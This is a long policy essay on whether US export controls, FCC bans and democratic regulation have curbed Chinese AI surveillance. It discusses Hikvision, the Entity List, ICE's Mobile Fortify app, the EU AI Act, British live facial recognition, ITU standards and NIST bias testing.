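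There is also little evidence that governments pressed Western hardware suppliers in any organized way to check their customers. Radio Free Asia's *China buys up US technology to keep tabs on its citizens* reported that police bodies in Xinjiang appear to have bought at least 481 hard drives made by the American companies Seagate and Western Digital in early 2022, some of them designed for surveillance video. The regional police had already been on the Entity List for more than two years. The sales may have been legal, since drives made outside the United States can fall outside the license requirement, but a supplier that checked its customers would have had good reason to stop them. A year later, The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reported the same problem with Nvidia processors.

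### The case that pressure works

After the 2019 listing, Hikvision's executives warned that the company might lose overseas customers but said it was large enough to withstand the curbs, according to TechCentral's *Hikvision warns of client losses after US curbs* (2019). A listing carries a stigma beyond its legal effect. A foreign bank or airport may prefer a supplier that Washington hasn't accused of helping to repress Uyghurs.

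The controls have force mainly because Chinese surveillance companies, according to Peterson and Hoffman, rely heavily on US chips and storage. A company that loses access to these parts has to redesign its products or buy through intermediaries, both of which cost money. Peterson and Hoffman also thought publicity was slowly making it harder for suppliers to claim they didn't know where their products went.

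The evidence for lost sales in the United States is better. Dahua has left the US market. In August 2026 two distributors, Resideo and ADI, agreed to stop selling Hikvision and Dahua products in Nebraska (Nebraska Attorney General, *Attorney General Hilgers secures commitment from Resideo and ADI*, 2026). The state had accused the distributors of marketing insecure cameras as safe.

### The case that it doesn't

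Peterson and Hoffman concluded in 2022 that no one could tell how well the restrictions were working. Supply chains were too opaque to show whether listed companies had replaced American parts. SenseTime needed less hardware than a camera maker and wrote most of its own software, so a ban on parts hurt it less. An American investment ban named one of SenseTime's subsidiaries instead of the parent company. Thousands of Chinese surveillance companies were not on the Entity List and could still buy American technology.

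The best recent evidence is *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), from C4ADS, a Washington research organization that traces illicit trade through public records. It uses government and corporate records to map surveillance purchases in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Local police bureaus make most of the purchases, largely through Chinese distributors, especially the three big telecommunications companies. Hikvision and Uniview remain major manufacturers of the equipment despite US sanctions. Kondi concludes that controls on named manufacturers affect less of the trade as China's own industry grows, and recommends also targeting distributors and end users. The control on foreign security agencies that BIS proposed in 2024 would have been one such measure.

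The Hikvision and Uniview contracts show that listing the main suppliers did not push them out of police work. The Entity List could never forbid Chinese companies from selling cameras to Chinese police, because those sales are domestic. It could only make the cameras worse or more expensive to build. Finding out whether it did would require comparing the price and performance of these products with what the companies could have made using unrestricted American parts, and nobody appears to have done this.

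Foreign technology has not disappeared from the system either. *Hardwired Repression*, a C4ADS report from May (Kondi, 2026), found references to American and Taiwanese products in Xinjiang government documents from 2024 and 2025. The chips specified in one set of documents were less powerful than the AI chips that need an export license. American chip controls are meant mainly to keep China from training and running the most advanced AI, and facial recognition takes far less computing power. According to the report, China Telecom Xinjiang runs at least four data centers in the region and has contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organization. US sanctions on China Telecom Xinjiang's parent company have not prevented this work.

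The Democratic minority on the House committee on competition with China made a similar complaint in November 2025. Its report, summarized in Biometric Update's *Report finds US technology still flowing into China's surveillance system*, found that American chips, cloud computing and AI development tools were still reaching Chinese surveillance firms. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed recent changes in US policy that gave human rights a lower priority. That is a partisan charge against a Republican administration, and some of the leaks, such as the hard drives of 2022, are older than the changes he criticizes. The report's recommendations are more useful than the blame, and include controls on Chinese firms' use of cloud services and closing the loopholes that let subsidiaries and distributors in third countries obtain controlled parts.

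### The FCC and Hikvision's American business

The FCC has gone further than any other US agency in blocking Chinese cameras. It put certain equipment from Hikvision, Dahua, Huawei, ZTE and Hytera on the Covered List in March 2021 and stopped approving new models in November 2022. Models it had already approved stayed on sale. In October 2025 the commissioners voted 3–0 to let the agency restrict those models too, and to refuse approval to devices containing parts from listed companies, as AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026) recounts. Hikvision sued that December, arguing that the FCC had exceeded its authority.

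The FCC used the first of these powers on June 26, 2026, in a public notice (FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology*, 2026). The notice prohibits importing and marketing the older models, but for Hikvision and others whose equipment is listed only for particular uses, the ban applies only to public safety, government buildings and other national security purposes. A ban covering critical infrastructure, such as power stations, is suspended because a federal court threw out the FCC's definition of that term in 2024 and the agency has not adopted another. Owners may keep using their cameras, and a shop could still legally buy an older model.

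Hikvision (2026) had strongly opposed the proposal, and small American installers objected too. One told the FCC that all of its annual revenue came from Hikvision products. The FCC answered that national security outweighed such losses and that other suppliers were available.

The rule on parts took effect on October 13, and the FCC first used it nine days later, against a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. Both contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary that advertises built-in face-detection algorithms, according to Smalley (2026), in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*.

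On December 2, Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026) reported that Hikvision had confirmed it would stop supplying surveillance cameras to the United States. The article adds that the company is "not necessarily leaving" the American security market, so it may keep selling other products there.

This largely removed Hikvision from the American market, but its effect on the rest of the company's business seems small. Hikvision had put its US sales at under 3 percent of overseas revenue and under 1 percent of total revenue, according to GMT8 Press' *U.S. Conducts Broad Removal of Millions of Chinese Electronic Products*. Hikvision (2026) reported that overseas revenue rose to 27.22 billion renminbi ($3.81 billion) in 2025, with strong growth in emerging markets. If the old share still held, American sales were at most about $114 million a year.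 Years of restrictions may partly explain why they were so small, and overseas sales might have grown faster without those restrictions. But Hikvision earns 29 percent of its revenue abroad, almost none of it in the United States, so it can give up American customers without changing what it sells elsewhere.

The FCC's aim also differed from Peterson's. It wanted to protect American networks from espionage, and a Chinese company could fully address that concern while still selling Uyghur-detection software to police in China.

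### Subsidiaries and rented computing power

An Entity List entry applies only to the organization it names, so a legally separate subsidiary can keep buying American goods unless BIS lists it too. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. The rule would have spared officials from listing each new subsidiary by name.

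The expansion of end-user controls to affiliates was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) then prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (DIGITIMES, 2026) links the extension to the two countries' trade truce. In December 2026 the loophole for affiliates is therefore open again, and whether it closes depends partly on negotiations that have little to do with surveillance.

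BIS has been stricter about computing power. A rule in effect since November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers abroad that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from renting what they are not allowed to import. It provides some of the cloud controls the House Democrats wanted and could make it harder for a surveillance company to train large models. It does not cover the less powerful chips that Kondi found in the Xinjiang documents, which Chinese buyers can still import without a license unless they are on the Entity List themselves.

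## Whether democracies have built a different model

Export controls can make Chinese cameras harder to build, but they don't give buyers a better option. Peterson's central argument is that democracies must provide one by setting an example. If they fail to govern surveillance well at home, Peterson writes, they will lose ground to authoritarian governments and find it harder to criticize abuses abroad.

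The argument depends on democracies' example influencing other governments. The mayors and security officials in Greitens's research mostly wanted less crime and a system that worked quickly, and Peterson offers no evidence that a better American privacy law would have changed their choice. Example probably matters more in negotiations over shared rules, where a government accused of abuse can point to the accuser's own conduct.

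### The contrast with China

In Peterson's account, private companies do most of the surveillance in the United States, mainly to sell targeted advertising. They generally give personal data to the government only when a court order or similar authority requires it, and agencies usually need a warrant to collect data themselves. China's police ministry, by contrast, reports on its surveillance only to the top Communist Party leadership. The National Intelligence Law leaves Chinese companies no plausible way to refuse a request for data.

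This was too generous to American law even in 2020. Biometric Update's *US election rolls over unresolved biometrics oversight debates* quotes a 2024 Congressional Research Service finding that no federal law specifically governed police use of facial recognition. Agencies can also buy commercially collected data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. According to a Human Rights Watch essay, Amnesty International found in 2017 that data on 1,845,071 people listed as Muslim in the United States was on sale for $138,380.

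Some of Peterson's own evidence complicates the contrast between democracies and China, such as Feldstein's finding that AI surveillance is common in advanced democracies. She recommends South Korea, Taiwan and New Zealand as models of restrained pandemic surveillance, but acknowledges in an endnote that the South Korean government shared so much information that people could identify and target individuals. She also lists New Zealand among democracies that tried out facial recognition without legal oversight or public notice, although the case she cites involves supermarkets.

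The South Korean case still supports part of her argument. The disclosures had exposed people's private lives, but in this democracy a public body could object. The country's human rights commission did so in March 2020, and within weeks health officials narrowed what they published.

### Western influence on Chinese policing

Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch agreed in 2021 that the United States should reform itself first, but she denied that it had a model to offer. To much of the world, she wrote, the contest was "little more than evil versus evil". The American government had practiced mass surveillance, and large American technology companies made their money by exploiting users' data. A substitute for Huawei would have to meet human rights standards itself, even if it came from a democracy.

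The Human Rights Watch essay adds that Western ideas helped to shape Chinese policing. British police pioneered the doctrine that intelligence should guide every operational decision, which inspired China's shift to "intelligence-led policing". Landasoft, a company that supplies police in Xinjiang, has said it wants to become the "Palantir of China", after the American data analysis company. The American war on terror gave Beijing a framework for presenting its repression of Uyghurs as counterterrorism. Western companies also sold equipment, and Peterson cites a study of the large part that the American company Cisco played in Golden Shield.

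This history makes it hard to treat Chinese surveillance as a purely foreign invention, but it doesn't show that the American and Chinese systems are equivalent. The essay concedes that the United States and China use similar technologies in "radically different legal and political contexts". American agencies answer, at least in principle, to courts, elected representatives and a free press.

Peterson and Hoffman base their 2022 argument on the same difference. In 2017 Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras capable of facial recognition, but the city doesn't use all their features because French law bans real-time facial recognition. Such protection can disappear quickly. In Myanmar, the military removed the safeguards against warrantless surveillance after it took power, when the capital already had 335 Huawei cameras.

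For the United States, Peterson and Hoffman propose a law that would require police to get a warrant before running a face search for a suspected crime. It would forbid searches on people peacefully exercising their First Amendment rights, such as protesters. Police would also have to post notices where they use the technology, and the algorithms would have to be explainable. The warrant rule is the most useful part, because someone outside the police decides whether the search can go ahead. The notices are much weaker. Peterson and Hoffman treat them as a way to obtain "implicit consent", but a person who has to cross a square to get to work can't meaningfully refuse.

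### American practice since 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general facial recognition market, Amazon stopped selling its software to police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. Peterson called these decisions commendable but insufficient. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and Congress still hasn't passed such a law. IBM, however, took a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics system that includes face matching.

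The pauses came from three of the many companies in the market. In *How to counter China's scary use of AI tech*, Scharre credits a grassroots backlash with slowing American use of facial recognition, and several cities and states banned police from using it. Neither the pauses nor the bans prevented the largest expansion since then, by federal immigration agencies.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began using an app called Mobile Fortify in the spring of 2025. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases and returns biographical details and any deportation order. NEC, the Japanese company that Feldstein listed among the sellers to Saudi Arabia, supplies the matching software. Bloomberg Law's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* reports that agents have used the app on American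 protesters as well as on suspected undocumented immigrants. This is close to the use Peterson and Hoffman wanted Congress to forbid.

People can't refuse a scan by ICE's facial recognition app, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years even if they show a citizen, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. A coalition complained in a letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025) that ICE had not carried out a privacy assessment specific to the app. beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* quotes a Wired investigation, which found that the app was not designed to identify people reliably in the street and cited an estimate that it had been used more than 100,000 times.

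The app was part of a large immigration operation in Minnesota in early 2026. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) calls its role "integral" and cites the city of Minneapolis's estimate of 4,000 arrests. The estimate doesn't show how many of those arrests began with a face scan.

ICE also plans to give local police a similar app. Cox (2026) obtained an internal document under which more than a thousand agencies could receive it (*ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). CBP would keep every photograph, including those that match nobody, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. Officers would use the app on people before knowing whether they were citizens, so the app as designed would inevitably collect citizens' faces.

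Members of Congress have proposed limits on facial recognition. The Facial Recognition Act of 2025 (text on congress.wiki) would generally require a court order to search a database of reference photographs, much as Peterson and Hoffman had suggested. In February 2026, four Democrats introduced a bill to ban ICE and CBP from using facial recognition and make them delete the data (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026). Neither bill has become law. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service report *Facial Recognition Technology* (Greene-Sanders, 2026) still listed disclosure, testing and accountability rules as options for Congress to consider.

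Oversight has been slow even where auditors made modest requests. GAO (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, recommended that the federal firearms agency track its staff's use of outside facial recognition systems and then assess the risks. By March 2026 the agency had not assessed them.

Peterson's contrast therefore holds only in part. Reporters learned about these apps through public records requests and leaked documents and published what they found, which would be extremely difficult in China. But agents were already scanning people by then, and no judge had to approve the scans beforehand.

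### Europe's ban and its exceptions

The European Union has gone furthest in writing a different model into law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, but in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

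The act also bans companies and governments from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or camera footage. It forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. This would rule out some predictive policing but allow software that flags places instead of people.

The act treats police searches of recorded footage as high-risk but does not ban them, so police can still identify people the morning after a demonstration. Hungary exposed this weakness in March 2025, when its parliament allowed police to use facial recognition on people attending banned assemblies, a measure aimed at the Budapest Pride march. The Hungarian system compares still images, which let the government argue that it was not live.

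The act doesn't cover national security. It also doesn't stop European companies from exporting systems that they couldn't legally sell to police at home, although importing countries could use the act as a model for their own laws.

### British live facial recognition

Britain, which is outside the EU, expanded police use of live facial recognition before promising a specific law to govern it. The cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist, and officers decide whether to stop anyone the software flags. In August 2020, two months before Peterson's brief appeared, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras. The force changed its policy and resumed using the technology.

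The government consulted on a new legal framework from December 2025 to February 2026. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026) announced the interior ministry's plans in November. Under these plans, police could use facial recognition only when they believed wanted people might be in an area. Independent tests would check the software for bias, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. By then the government had committed £11 million to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition.

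The ministry's evidence that the cameras work comes mainly from Croydon, in south London, where fixed cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. Recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the previous year. The arrests are good evidence that police found people they were looking for, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that the cameras work, because the ministry gives no comparison with similar areas that had no cameras.

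Police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were on a watchlist because of their status, and the stops gave police no reason to arrest them. Checking on such people may be justified, but it goes beyond searching for wanted suspects, which the ministry describes as the limit in its planned law.

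William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but wants much more detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He had also seen police forces use the technology in different ways. The government had not yet introduced to Parliament the Police Reform Bill, which would contain the new rules.

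The uses of facial recognition are also multiplying. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes official documents on live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, which does not require anyone to have committed a crime. The3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in immigration records could cause cameras to flag people who have the right to be there. More accurate face matching would not solve this, because the camera would have correctly identified someone whose record was wrong.

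### Dialogues among allies

There is no sign that DRL ever ran the Track 1.5 dialogues that Peterson proposed for comparing such laws. The closest equivalent came in March 2023, when the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that the United States chaired that year, published nonbinding guiding principles on government use of surveillance technologies, including cameras paired with AI.

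DRL is now poorly placed to take up the idea. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused it of having become a platform for left-wing activists, then moved it under a new foreign assistance office. The State Department laid off many of DRL's staff that July. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Freedom Online Coalition.

Peterson also hoped to use the Global Partnership on AI to draft alternative facial recognition standards. Its 15 founding members had launched it in June 2020 to promote AI based on human rights, and it merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. It has mostly produced research and policy advice, and does not seem to have drafted the standards.

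### How a proposal becomes an ITU standard

An ITU standard starts as a written proposal from a government or a member company to a study group, a committee that handles one technical field. If the group accepts the topic, its members revise a draft over several meetings. A technical draft can then go through a fast procedure in which members have four weeks to comment, and it passes if nobody raises a substantive objection. Drafts with implications for regulation or policy go through a slower procedure that includes formally consulting governments.

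The finished standard is voluntary. It becomes binding when a regulator copies it into national rules or a city requires it in a contract. Countries that lack the specialists to write their own standards have good reason to adopt it, and companies whose products already meet it then have an advantage over competitors.

In 2019 the Financial Times obtained leaked proposals from China Mobile, China Telecom, Dahua and ZTE. Peterson and Hoffman describe the proposals as very similar to Chinese domestic standards. The companies recommended facial recognition for police to use in public spaces, for employers to check attendance, and for libraries, where police could compare visitors with a national list of fugitives. Scharre notes that some of the proposals would have stored a person's race in a database, which could help police profile minorities. Where to watch people is a policy choice, and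 a fast technical procedure is poorly suited to making it.

Western companies had little reason to compete in setting standards. Sending one engineer to take part costs about $300,000 a year in work and travel, and a company can't easily recover the money because its rivals may use the same standard. When NIST, the American standards agency, asked for advice, 12 of the 15 industry groups that replied recommended public subsidies. Peterson and Hoffman adopted the idea and also proposed that the State Department work with technical experts on rival standards.

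The evidence that other countries have adopted China's standards is weaker than the warnings suggest. Peterson wrote in 2020 that developing countries often adopt ITU standards. Two years later, she and Hoffman wrote that countries across Africa, Asia and the Middle East had widely adopted China's facial recognition standards. They don't name any of these countries, and they cite the same December 2019 newspaper article that the brief used. That article described proposals that were still under discussion. The leak is good evidence of what Chinese companies wanted, but it can't show how many governments adopted their proposals.

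### Cameras that hide faces

Peterson's technical alternative is a camera system that can count people or detect an accident without revealing who is there. Software finds the faces in each frame and blurs them, covers them or replaces them with artificial ones, ideally inside the camera before the footage leaves it. Some systems discard the image, keeping only a number or an outline of each body. Others encrypt the original faces so that someone with a key can restore them.

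Peterson and Hoffman favor a reversible system that would hide every face in a crowd and reveal only those that investigators need. If the police hold the key and need nobody's permission to use it, they can reveal every face, so the protection depends on the same warrants that American law doesn't yet require.

Hiding a face doesn't always hide who someone is. If the software misses a face in a single frame, that frame may be enough to identify the person. Three computer scientists showed in 2016 that neural networks could often recognize people in blurred or pixelated pictures. Clothes, gait and a regular route to work can also identify someone. Peterson's recommendation cites Traces AI, a startup that tracked people by their clothing and general appearance instead of their faces. The Chinese firm Potevio used a similar approach to track people in masks, which suggests that avoiding facial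 recognition is a poor test of whether a system protects privacy.

Peterson gives the example of a T-shirt that defeats cameras with a printed pattern that confuses software for detecting people. In its designers' physical tests, the shirt hid its wearer from one detection program more than half the time. It might not work against a different program, and it wouldn't hide the wearer from a person watching the screen.

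### What NIST tests show

Peterson also wanted NIST to expand its work on errors that affect women and people of color more often. NIST's 2019 study of 189 algorithms, which she cites, found that when comparing two photographs, many wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests the choice of training photographs matters. The most accurate algorithms tended to have the smallest gaps.

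NIST still runs the program, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, and publishes error rates by sex, age and region of birth for the algorithms that developers submit. Products still differ so much that a police force can learn little about the software it is buying from a general claim about whether facial recognition is biased.

In December 2025 the British government published test results for the facial recognition algorithm that police forces used to search stored photographs. At one setting, it returned false matches in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people, including 9.9 percent for Black women. The Home Office says a replacement, which it describes as highly accurate and without bias, will be available in 2027.

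Systems can also perform better in laboratory tests than in the field. NIST's tests rely heavily on photographs such as mugshots and visa pictures, while an immigration agent may be pointing a phone at someone who is moving or turning away in poor light. Peterson and Hoffman suggested that NIST could also refuse to test companies whose technology contributes to human rights abuses. That would deny Chinese firms a ranking they can use in their marketing, but the United States would know less about how well their products work.
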